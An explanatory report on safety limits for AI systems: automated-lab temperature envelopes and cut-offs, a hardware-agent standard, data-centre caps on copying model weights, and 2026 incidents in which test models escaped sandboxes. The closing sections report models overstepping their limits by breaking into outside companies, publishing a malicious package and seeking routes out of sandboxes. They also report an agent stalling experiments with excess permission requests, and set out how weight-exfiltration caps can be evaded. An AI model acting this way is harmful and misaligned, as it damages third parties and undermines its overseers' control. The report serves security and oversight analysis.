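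The manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation, backed by evidence for the new use, to market the system for teenagers or for another camera. However, FDA guidance from January 2025 allows companies to send doctors journal articles and other truthful scientific information about unapproved uses, if they also explain the information's limitations and state that the FDA has not approved the use.

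The label's limits on patients and cameras thus depend on clinic staff, much as Autopilot's road restrictions depended on drivers. Doctors have more training for that decision than drivers had, and a professional duty to the patient. The manufacturer also has a financial reason to care how clinics use its product. According to the 2026 review, it takes on liability by contract in place of the clinicians, which is exceptional. This gives it good reason to refuse doubtful photographs, since it may have to pay for a missed diagnosis, while the patient bears most of the burden of a refusal.

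## Automated laboratories with limits on temperature and other conditions

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI plans experiments and machines carry them out. To find a better catalyst, for example, the AI proposes a recipe, a robot measures out the chemicals, a reactor heats them and an instrument analyses the product. The AI then uses the result to choose the next recipe, and the cycle can run day and night with nobody in the room.

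A laboratory AI chooses temperatures, pressures and flow rates itself, unlike an eye-screening system, which only judges the photographs people give it, so its operating limits have to cover its commands as well as its surroundings. The limits also have to replace some of a chemist's experience. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and other Chinese institutions, notes that a trained chemist recognises the signs of a reaction about to run out of control and steps in. Ordinary control software may check only that a command is in the right form, so it could accept "heat to 150 °C" even when that temperature is dangerous for the chemicals in the flask.

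### Two kinds of temperature limit

A process temperature is one that the system sets, such as the temperature of a reactor. Its limit depends on the chemistry. Above 80 °C, for example, a solvent might boil or a product might decompose. The surrounding temperature is that of the room or cabinet that houses the sensors, batteries and computers, and its limit depends on the equipment. Software can block a command that would overheat a reactor, but it can't stop a heatwave from warming the room, so the operator has to cool the room or switch the equipment off.

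On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in the United Kingdom passed 40 °C for the first time on record, several cooling systems failed at once in one of Google's London data centres. Google shut down some of the machines to protect them from the heat, and some cloud customers lost service for hours. Shutting down was safe for the computers, but a laboratory whose AI ran on them could have lost its planner in the middle of a reaction. A reactor therefore needs a safe fallback state that doesn't depend on those computers.

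The surrounding temperature can also spoil an instrument's work without damaging it. QuEra builds quantum computers that depend on lasers held at exact frequencies. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) says that temperature, vibration and pressure push a laser off its frequency all day. Feedback circuits keep correcting the laser, and when they fail, the machine stops. Over several weeks in a busy laboratory, one test laser jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times without anyone deliberately disturbing it, though QuEra does not say how many were due to temperature.

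Slow changes are harder to notice than a stopped machine. The National Academies warn that gradual shifts in an AI system's inputs, such as those from a sensor collecting dirt, can degrade its performance and are difficult to detect. If a warm room makes a thermometer read 2 degrees too low, a reactor can run 2 degrees above its limit while every reading looks normal.

### How well language models recognise laboratory hazards

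Laboratories would need fewer outside checks if the AI reliably detected dangers in its own plans. Zhou and colleagues tested this ability with LabSafety Bench, which contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks. None of the 19 models they tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage on the open-ended tasks, which are closer to laboratory work because they don't supply possible answers.

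Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but even much better ones would miss some dangers. If an AI wrote 1,000 hazardous plans a year and noticed the danger in 99% of them, ten would still go ahead.

*Safe-SDL* uses such benchmark results to argue that a laboratory needs safety checks outside the model. The results support this, but they don't show that the framework's own checks would catch the hazards that models miss.

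### Limits and the safety envelope

The framework describes the state of the laboratory as a list of numbers, x, which includes temperatures, pressures, the positions of robot arms and the stock of each chemical. Each limit is a function cᵢ(x) that must not rise above zero. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of states that satisfy every limit:

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

For a reactor with a limit of 80 °C, the function is c = T − 80, where T is the temperature of its contents. At 70 °C, c is −10, which is allowed, and at 85 °C, c is 5, which is not. The same form can express a fire code's maximum stock of a solvent or a zone that a robot arm may not enter.

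The safety envelope is the set of states from which the system can still be kept within these limits. A reactor at 79 °C is within an 80 °C limit, but it is already outside its safety envelope if it is heating too fast to be stopped before 80 °C. The envelope therefore depends on what the equipment can do, such as how quickly it can cool. *Safe-SDL* describes the envelope with a function h(x) that is zero or more inside it and negative outside.

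To keep the system inside, the framework uses a control barrier function, a method from control engineering that restricts how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The constant γ sets how cautious the rule is. As the system nears the edge of the envelope, h shrinks, and so does the maximum speed at which it may move toward that edge.

### A worked example of the heating rule

The figures in this example are invented. Let the reactor have a limit of 80 °C, let h = 80 − T and let γ be 0.1 per minute. Since h falls exactly as fast as the temperature rises, the rule becomes:

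heating rate ≤ 0.1 × (80 − T) degrees per minute

| Temperature | Fastest permitted heating, degrees per minute | Earliest arrival after starting at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 6 | 0 minutes |
| 70 °C | 1 | 18 minutes |
| 78 °C | 0.2 | 34 minutes |
| 79 °C | 0.1 | 41 minutes |

If the heater always runs at the fastest permitted rate, the temperature after t minutes is 80 − 60e^(−0.1t) °C, which approaches 80 °C but never reaches it.

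The controller changes the AI's command as little as possible. At 70 °C, it passes a command to heat at 0.5 degrees per minute unchanged, but reduces a command of 3 degrees per minute to 1. A larger γ would allow faster heating close to the limit, but the equipment would then have to slow the heating more sharply at the end.

The guarantee holds only if the controller can reduce the heating rate whenever the rule requires it, and a real heater may not allow that. Suppose a hot jacket surrounds the reactor and must be 50 degrees hotter than the contents to warm them by 1 degree per minute. At 70 °C the contents are warming at that rate, as the rule allows, so the jacket is at 120 °C. If the controller now switches the heater off, the contents will still warm to 95 °C, halfway between the two temperatures, assuming the jacket and contents have the same heat capacity and no heat escapes.

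The system breaks the rule well before it exceeds the limit. When the contents reach 72 °C, the jacket has cooled to 118 °C but still warms them by 0.92 degrees per minute, and the rule allows only 0.8. The heater is already off, so the controller cannot reduce the heating any further.

The mistake was to define h by the temperature of the contents alone. A better envelope keeps the 80 °C limit on the contents and also requires the temperature halfway between the contents and the jacket to stay at or below 80 °C. This excludes states in which the jacket holds too much heat. When the contents are at 70 °C, for example, the jacket can be at most 90 °C, and the contents warm by at most 0.4 degrees per minute.

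A reaction that releases heat can break the guarantee even with the heater off. Suppose that at 78 °C a reaction warms the contents by 0.5 degrees per minute and the cooling system, at full power, removes 0.4. The temperature rises by 0.1 degrees per minute, which is half of what the rule allows. But reactions speed up as they get hotter. If this one's heat output doubles with every 10 degrees, the temperature rises by 0.14 degrees per minute at 79 °C, where the rule allows 0.1. It passes 80 °C about 15 minutes after it was at 78 °C, although the cooling has stayed at full power. It then rises faster and faster until the chemicals run out, which chemists call thermal runaway.

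If the cooling system could remove 0.6 degrees per minute instead of 0.4, the same reaction would stay under control. Cooling water is often warmer in summer and removes less heat, so a recipe that is safe in winter could then cause a runaway reaction. The surrounding temperature can therefore affect safety even if every sensor and computer tolerates it.

*Safe-SDL* states the underlying assumption that the controls have enough influence over the quantities that matter for safety. Checking this for a particular reactor requires measuring how much heat the reaction releases and how much the cooling removes, because testing the controller's code would not reveal that the assumption is false.

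### Why laboratories add an independent cut-off

Even a correct temperature rule fails if its sensor fails. If the sensor sticks at 60 °C, the rule keeps allowing heating at 2 degrees per minute, whatever the real temperature, for as long as the sensor stays stuck. An independent cut-off has its own sensor and switch, and cuts the heater's power without involving the controller or the AI. Like the gate switch on a robot's fence, it works regardless of what the program has commanded.

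The benefit of the cut-off depends on it failing independently of the controller. If the controller fails in one run out of 1,000 and the cut-off fails one time in 100 when it is needed, both fail in one run out of 100,000. If they share a thermometer and it fails, the cut-off adds no protection.

Where engineers put the cut-off's sensor also matters. In the jacket example, cutting the power when the contents reach 80 °C would be far too late. A cut-off that never lets the jacket itself exceed 80 °C solves the problem, because the jacket cannot heat the contents above its own temperature. This slows the heating. With the jacket held at 80 °C, the contents warm by 0.02 × (80 − T) degrees per minute, a fifth of the rate the original rule allowed, and take almost three hours to reach 78 °C instead of 34 minutes.

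Cutting the heater's power does not stop a reaction that makes its own heat. For vessels under high pressure, *Safe-SDL* describes rupture disks and relief valves, which open when the pressure gets too high, even if the control system has failed. They prevent an explosion after the process has exceeded its limits, and the chemicals they release have to go somewhere safe.

It is better to limit how much heat the chemicals can release. If the unreacted chemicals could warm the vessel's contents by at most 5 °C, a reaction at 70 °C cannot exceed 75 °C unless the heater or its stored heat warms it further. The framework recommends such built-in limits for materials research, where some processes exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for a human to react.

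### Checking an action before it runs

The barrier rule acts while an experiment is running. *Safe-SDL* also proposes a check beforehand, borrowed from the way databases handle transactions, which either complete fully or leave the data unchanged. The steps are:

1. The AI requests a change, and the system logs the request and the reasoning behind it.
2. The system reserves the equipment so that no other process can use it, and reads the sensors.
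3. A simulation of the laboratory, called a digital twin, runs the whole action, including the temperatures on the way to the target.
4. A program outside the AI, the safety kernel, compares the simulated path with the limits and the safety envelope.
5. If the path passes, the machines carry out the action, and they abort if the sensors depart too far from the prediction.
6. The system confirms that the final state matches the request and releases the equipment.

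Simulating the whole path matters because an action can pass through a dangerous temperature before ending at a safe one. In the framework's main example, the AI proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the safety kernel rejects the action and requests a slower addition. The AI then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel approves. Slow addition keeps the reaction from releasing heat faster than the cooling can remove it and prevents large amounts of unreacted material from building up.

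*Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention on UniLabOS, existing software for running automated laboratories, but it reports no measured temperatures. It also lists kinds of incidents from real laboratories, such as reactions that overwhelmed their cooling after an AI recommended the conditions, without saying how many there were. It leaves results from deployments to later versions. The individual parts have a firmer basis. The mathematics of barrier functions is well established, and a system called Osprey already requires a person to approve each plan before it reaches the hardware. But nobody has yet shown with measurements that the whole combination prevents accidents.

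The framework's weakest part is probably its simulation. Chemists know how much heat to expect from a familiar reaction, but a self-driving laboratory exists largely to try unfamiliar ones. For those, the framework relies on cautious assumptions until experiments supply better data. A laboratory that stays strictly within well-understood conditions will discover less. The researchers hope future systems can widen their own limits as they learn, but they list this as an open problem.

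The check also depends on knowing what is in the vessel. *Safe-SDL* describes a case where an AI-directed synthesis produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system continued as if the synthesis had worked. This produced a useless mixture and nobody was hurt, but a dangerous step can pass the check if the simulation starts from the wrong chemical. The laboratory added a second measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, which distinguishes molecules by their structure.

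The framework would let a laboratory run with less supervision, typically after hundreds of successful operations without an incident. This is a weak test for rare accidents because, by the rule for failure-free testing, 300 operations without an incident rule out only incident rates above about 1 in 100.

### The Model Hardware Standard

A company can put some limits directly into the software that operates each machine. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a shared specification for connecting AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, to physical devices such as microscopes, lasers and robot arms. It works with models from any developer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced the standard in August 2026 as a research preview for selected laboratories and manufacturers. It began as a collaboration with the Janelia research campus of the Howard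 Hughes Medical Institute.

The central part is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. Agents use it to "read" a value, such as the current temperature, or "write" one, such as a new target temperature. Users describe the device in ordinary language, either by typing a description or by answering an agent's questions. The driver turns these descriptions into a reference file for the agent that lists what the device measures, what it can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The manufacturer of a heavy robot arm can restrict its speeds and angles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

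QuEra, which took part in the preview, reports that the standard enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the connection to the hardware, independently of the model. An agent that misreads the reference file should therefore be unable to exceed a limit. But the driver enforces whatever limit it is given, so if a user enters 180 °C as the maximum for a reactor that is safe only up to 80 °C, the driver will allow 180 °C. A separate hardware cut-off would be needed to catch that error.

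Limits on individual devices may also miss dangerous combinations. A heater at 70 °C and a pump adding catalyst at full speed can each be within limits but together cause a runaway reaction. A laboratory would need a rule that covers both devices, as in *Safe-SDL*, or an interlock that slows the pump when the reactor is hot.

The most direct published test of the limits comes from Carnegie Mellon University. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a technology company's review of the early projects, reports that researchers there created six faults:

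- a missing sample plate
- a rotated sample plate
- a busy plate reader
- a disconnected camera
- a device that did not respond
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but a system that misses a third of all faults would still catch six randomly chosen ones about 9% of the time. The six faults also concerned the state of the equipment, and none was a chemically dangerous instruction to working equipment.

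The biotechnology company Genentech found a harmless problem of the second sort. Claude was controlling a machine that transfers liquids when bubbles in a protein solution caused errors. According to noze, Claude tried again in the same well, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Each attempt was presumably within the machine's limits. After the researchers explained the cause, Claude moved to a clean well and mixed less. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

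QuEra reduced its dependence on its AI agent, Claude, by taking it out of routine operation. Claude experimented on equipment worth about $700,000, within limits that people had set, and wrote a program that returns a laser to its correct frequency. The program runs without Claude, and engineers can read every line of it. In 700 trials with seven kinds of disturbance, it succeeded 695 times, usually within seconds; an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes. It correctly reported all five failures.

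QuEra also let Claude tune the laser inside what the company calls a "hard safety envelope". In about 12,500 trials, the system detected and reversed every setting that made the laser lose its frequency. This envelope is looser than the one in *Safe-SDL* because the laser could leave the desired state as long as it came back. That suits a laser, which loses only a few seconds of work, but not a chemical reactor, where returning to the previous setting can't undo a runaway reaction.

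Claude's caution slowed these experiments. It often stopped to ask permission before steps it judged even slightly risky, and noze reports that some experiments then sat idle all night. QuEra's team preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. Well-tested limits could reduce such delays, because people could let the agent continue without approval wherever a mistake would be minor and reversible.

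The standard's specification was not public at the end of August 2026, so outsiders could not judge how strong its limits are. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, from a software project taking part in the preview, says that agents operate within a device's limits "by default", but nobody outside the preview could check whether an agent or a user can override that default. It also says that Anthropic and Janelia are still validating the safety design. Anthropic plans to publish the standard as open source, together with safety findings from the preview. Some equipment will also face a legal test in Europe, because the EU's Machinery Regulation begins to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web.

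## Data centres that limit physical access and outbound traffic

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's monitoring or blocks on dangerous requests. Developers therefore restrict who can reach the machines that hold the weights and how much data those machines can send out.

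Stealing a model saves most of the cost of making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Besides the weights, a thief needs the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

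The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can take up terabytes, which makes them slow to copy, whereas an engineer can memorise the architecture. Most users need only the model's answers, so a developer can restrict access to the weights without stopping normal use.

### Keeping intruders out and data in

A data centre's restrictions keep people away from the machines, as the fence around a factory robot does, but they also keep data from leaving. A locked door stops an intruder from reaching a server, and a search at the door stops an employee from leaving with copied data. A firewall can block a hacker's incoming commands and the outgoing transfer of stolen data.

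Physical and network limits depend on each other. A slow network connection gives little protection if someone can plug a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive into the server, and guards can't stop a remote hacker.

In one design RAND suggests, a server holding the weights has one connection that only takes in code and data, and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes per hour. Researchers can run any program on the weights but can take out only about 3.5 gigabytes a year.

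### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, on interviews with about 30 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies. Each level describes the attackers a system should withstand and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical access | Hardware | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's guarded data centre | Modern machines with standard protections | A firewall, and encryption whenever weights cross the internet |
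| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Authorised people only, with a log of visitors | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | Access only through the internal network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two locked doors or guarded checkpoints on every route; frequent sweeps for intruders | Machines that run nothing less secure | Approved interfaces that make copying hard, for example by capping output at 1% of the weights' size per year |
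| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | No one or two people can get in without further approval; no phones or laptops nearby | Separate machines without cameras or Wi-Fi, and with USB ports removed or glued shut | A hardware cap on all connections together, for example 5% of the weights' size per year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Armed guards; nobody works alone | Frequent inspection for tampering; mathematical proof that key components work correctly | An isolated network that releases at most 50 gigabytes a month, or sealed devices that run the model but can't output its weights |

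Unlike at SL3, RAND doesn't trust software to enforce the limits at critical points at SL4, and suggests cables with limited capacity. Even an intruder who has taken over every program in the building can't make such a cable carry more data than it was built to carry.

RAND also proposes testing SL4 from the inside, using a program placed among the protected machines that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an outside address. If it succeeded, engineers would learn of a gap that a thief could exploit.

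The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore offers the levels as rough benchmarks, not a certification standard. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Changes since 2024 and what developers claim

The five levels remain the common reference, and later work has mostly added to them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the highest level into detailed requirements, assuming an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group independent of RAND that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

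Their draft, published in March 2026, proposes putting a company's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where machines may run only code the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, even to the rest of the isolated network. The draft mainly considers a company that uses its most capable model for in-house AI research, so the design does not need to support public access to the model.

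RAND has also extended its method to the techniques and know-how behind better models, for which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five new security levels. Somebody can give away such an insight in a short conversation, which no limit on a data centre's outbound traffic would prevent.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed a RAND level in the security statements they published in August 2026. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that companies' current levels are not public. Anthropic has used its own scale, on which the ASL-3 standard covers roughly the same attackers as SL3, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. But a company can aim to stop the same attackers without adopting all of RAND's measures, so meeting ASL-3 doesn't show that it has reached SL3.

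### How a cap slows a theft

A cap on outbound traffic, the data that a cluster of computers sends to outside networks, limits how fast anything can be copied out. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), sending them out at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18 days.

A thief may not need all 2 terabytes. If the developer stores each weight with 16 bits, the thief can round it to 4 bits, and RAND says models still work decently at that precision. Many models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Together, these two steps would reduce 2 terabytes to 125 gigabytes.

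| Outbound limit | All 2 terabytes | Reduced copy of 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18 days | 28 hours |
| 50 gigabytes per month (SL5) | 3 years and 4 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of the weights' size per year (SL4) | 20 years | 15 months |

RAND recommends assuming that the weights are at most a tenth of their actual size. The 5% cap would then allow 10 gigabytes a year, and the reduced copy would take more than 12 years to transfer out.

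For a model of this size, the SL5 figure allows more data out than the SL4 figure. The two would be equal for a 12-terabyte model. However, the SL4 cap still applies to the network at SL5, and the 50 gigabytes must also cover discs and documents that people carry out.

A cap on outbound traffic must apply to the total across all connections. If 1,000 servers each have their own limit of 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls all of them can send a different piece of the weights from each and copy out a 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes.

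### What the delay buys

Nobody can reliably investigate an alarm and respond to it within 27 minutes, especially at night. Over 18 days, a security team has time to notice unusual traffic, find the source and disconnect it. If the team takes 24 hours, a thief sending data at 10 megabits per second gets 108 gigabytes. That is about 5% of the full weights but 86% of the reduced copy, so the team's margin depends on which one the thief is sending.

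If nobody detects the theft, a cap of 10 megabits per second on outbound traffic only delays the loss of the weights by 18 days. A much lower cap can protect the weights even without detection, because a model that takes 12 years to steal will be obsolete by the time the copy is complete.

A thief can also try to avoid detection by sending data more slowly. Using only 1% of a 10-megabit connection might look like normal traffic, and the reduced copy would still take less than four months to send. Monitoring therefore has to add up small flows over months as well as look for sudden peaks.

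### Letting the model's answers through

A cap on outbound traffic works because text is much smaller than a model's weights. At 4 bytes per token and 50 tokens per second, one person's answers use 200 bytes per second. Ignoring the technical data sent with each message, a connection of 10 megabits per second could serve 6,250 people at once.

A popular service loses this advantage. A million people reading answers at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to send out the full weights in under three hours. The SL4 cap of 5% a year would be too strict for such a service, because a site holding the 2-terabyte model could serve only about 16 people at a time. RAND gives the 5% as an example and says setting the figure accurately requires more research.

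Developers can restrict the kind of traffic as well as the amount. At SL4, RAND recommends that every connection pass through simple hardware that accepts only requests to use or train the model. For public services at SL5, it proposes sealed devices that could run a model but never output its weights, though it knew of no such device. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less data, for example by releasing only the model's final answer and not its intermediate reasoning. They acknowledge that a cap on outbound data is unsuitable if the necessary outputs are not much smaller than the model.

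Caps on outbound traffic are easiest to apply to clusters used for training and research, because the results people need from them can be small. Machines that serve the public need to send out more data, and they hold copies of the same weights. RAND warns that protecting one copy well does little good if a thief can take another.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying the weights. The limits were among more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

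The company expected the limits on outbound traffic to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the model weights before anyone noticed, which implies that the limits were not yet that low. To introduce them, engineers first had to find out what data was leaving and why, which was a useful side effect.

By August 2026 Anthropic had gone further and was blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under default blocking, a system can contact only the destinations that engineers have put on an allowlist, whereas a computer on an ordinary office network can usually contact any address that nobody has blocked. A thief then has to find a permitted connection and hide the weights in its traffic, and a cap limits how fast the weights can leave.

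Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights. Most of this work came from a company-wide effort that began in April 2026, after Anthropic concluded that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that its defences included controls on outbound traffic, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). It tightened these controls in the summer of 2026, after its models escaped from a test environment and it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

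OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now separates its riskier research from the internet with several controls, so that defeating one is not enough for an intruder or a model to get out. OpenAI has also reduced permanent access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

Anthropic introduced its 2025 limits to guard against thieves, while OpenAI strengthened its isolation mainly to guard against its own models. The same barrier can serve both purposes, since neither a thief nor a model can use a blocked connection to steal weights or attack an outside computer. Neither company has stated the size of any cap or the number of exceptions to any block, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

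### What the limits cost researchers

OpenAI says that meeting its new standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August 2026, many of its Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, although this figure includes monitoring the models' behaviour as well as their network traffic.

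Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Outbound limits were only one part of that programme, so these figures overstate how much product work the limits alone displaced.

These restrictions also make safety research harder. Popular programs for studying how a model works internally need to read all its weights, which RAND's SL3 interfaces would prevent. Researchers would have to work in an isolated room, accept a cap on their results or wait for new tools. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving its safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

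The strictest limits could also change how companies train models. Training across several data centres requires them to exchange large amounts of data, but Thiergart and colleagues would not allow a direct network link between enclaves. Companies would have to move any data above the cap on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that one delivery a day might work for some kinds of training, but concede that training across several sites may be infeasible.

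The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about caps on outbound traffic. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. They may have disagreed partly because possible caps vary widely. A limit of 10 megabits per second would hardly affect a researcher who needs only text and charts, but it would stop one who has to move terabytes between sites.

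### Insiders

An employee who is allowed to enter the building and use the weights has already passed most of the barriers. An attacker can gain such a person's help by bribery, by extortion or by placing a spy among a company's job applicants, according to *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Nevo, who led the work on RAND's 2024 report.

RAND recommends limiting how many people can access a model's weights and what they can do with them. At SL3, it would allow up to 100 people to run their own programs on the weights under an output cap, up to 50 to use the weights directly in an isolated room, and up to 20 to make copies. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions also helps, because a spy then has to recruit or deceive a colleague.

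A cap on outbound data is one of the few measures that still work when the thief is an insider. If each of RAND's 50 approved accounts could send out one gigabyte a month, as RAND suggests, all 50 people would have to conspire for two and a half months to steal the reduced copy, and one person acting alone would need more than ten years. This holds only if the insider can't change the cap or bring in a drive, so the higher security levels enforce the cap in hardware and forbid personal devices.

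Anthropic's 2025 policy put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope for ASL-3, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. In May 2025 the company said it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

Companies that rent their data centres also depend on the owner's staff. RAND suspects that cloud providers' standard services can't meet its SL4 requirements for isolation, which call for at least a separate room for the AI company's machines.

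The model itself can act as an insider if it tries to copy its own weights to another computer. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a later guide, recommends restricting language models' access to networks and internal services, partly because of insider threats. Thiergart and colleagues expect many defences against foreign states to work against such a model too, but their first draft includes no measures specifically for this. A model that writes code for the cluster might find or create a gap in a software block, but it could not increase the physical capacity of a cable.

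### When the weights are public

These limits cannot protect a model's weights once the developer has published them. Anyone can then download the weights, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies. Outbound limits can still stop the developer's own copy from contacting other computers, but they have no effect on copies that other people run.

The objection is weaker for unpublished models, but it still applies. If another company publishes an equally capable model a year later, a cap on outbound traffic that would delay theft by 20 years has protected those capabilities for only one year. That year may still be valuable, for instance if software companies use it to fix flaws the model could exploit. A developer that expects such a short lead has less reason to pay for the strictest limits.

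A developer that keeps a model's weights secure can still publish them later, but can't undo their publication. RAND therefore argues that before releasing weights, developers should consider whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

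## Training and testing frontier models without the live internet

The network blocks that guard a model's weights also protect outsiders from the model. That protection became urgent in 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. By October, both developers were restricting their newest models' access to the live internet, as opposed to stored copies of web pages.

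### Why agents had internet access

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent that will browse websites and use apps for customers has to practise both, and an agent that writes software has to install packages, the ready-made code that most programs depend on. A live internet connection is the easiest way to provide these websites, apps and packages.

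The agent usually acts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that carry out what the model decides to do, such as editing a presentation. They are meant to restrict which code the model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. OpenAI disabled internet access for some tasks, but it let models reach an outside company's package service to install software.

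Hacking tests depend on the sandbox even more. To measure how well a model can hack, testers switch off the safeguards that block hacking in the released product. OpenAI ran the models involved in its July incident without the usual safeguards because it expected them to stay in the sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Because the sandbox had replaced those safeguards, little other protection remained when it failed.

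Earlier models had also made sandboxes look stronger than they were. OpenAI wrote in July that when those models met a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. A newer model often kept trying, and it sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. A flaw in a sandbox can go unnoticed for years if nothing tests it, so one model's failure to escape is weak evidence that the sandbox will contain the next.

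The risk of a break-out also grows with the number of runs. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-out, the chance of at least one break-out over 10,000 runs is 63%. Anthropic notes that evaluators run hacking tests many thousands of times and that these tests favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles.

### The incidents of 2026 in order

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It examined each type of work separately before letting that work resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned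 to release.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents from its hacking tests. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. In September Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

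The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported another incident on 4 August. Models from OpenAI and a second developer had gone beyond the scope of a test that began on 25 July.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and question a public chatbot. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool had returned nothing helpful, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. OpenAI had already moved its frontier training to an offline environment that was supposed to prevent such incidents. The company paused frontier training and restarted it on 1 October, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

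Anthropic began to restrict its newest models' access to the open internet around 9 October, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI announced its own policy on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The policy was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

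### Open boundaries, flawed boundaries and permitted access

These incidents had different causes, and a check that would have prevented one might have done nothing about another.

| Cause | Incidents | Most useful precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had closed the boundary | All four Anthropic incidents | Try to reach an outside address before the test |
| The boundary had a flaw | OpenAI's incidents in July and on 20 September | Have skilled attackers search for a way out |
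| Testers had allowed internet access | The AISI incident | Watch what the model does and stop it if it goes beyond the task |

The same outside partner built all the tests in Anthropic's four incidents. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the sandbox. Trying to load a public web page from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed the mistake within a minute.

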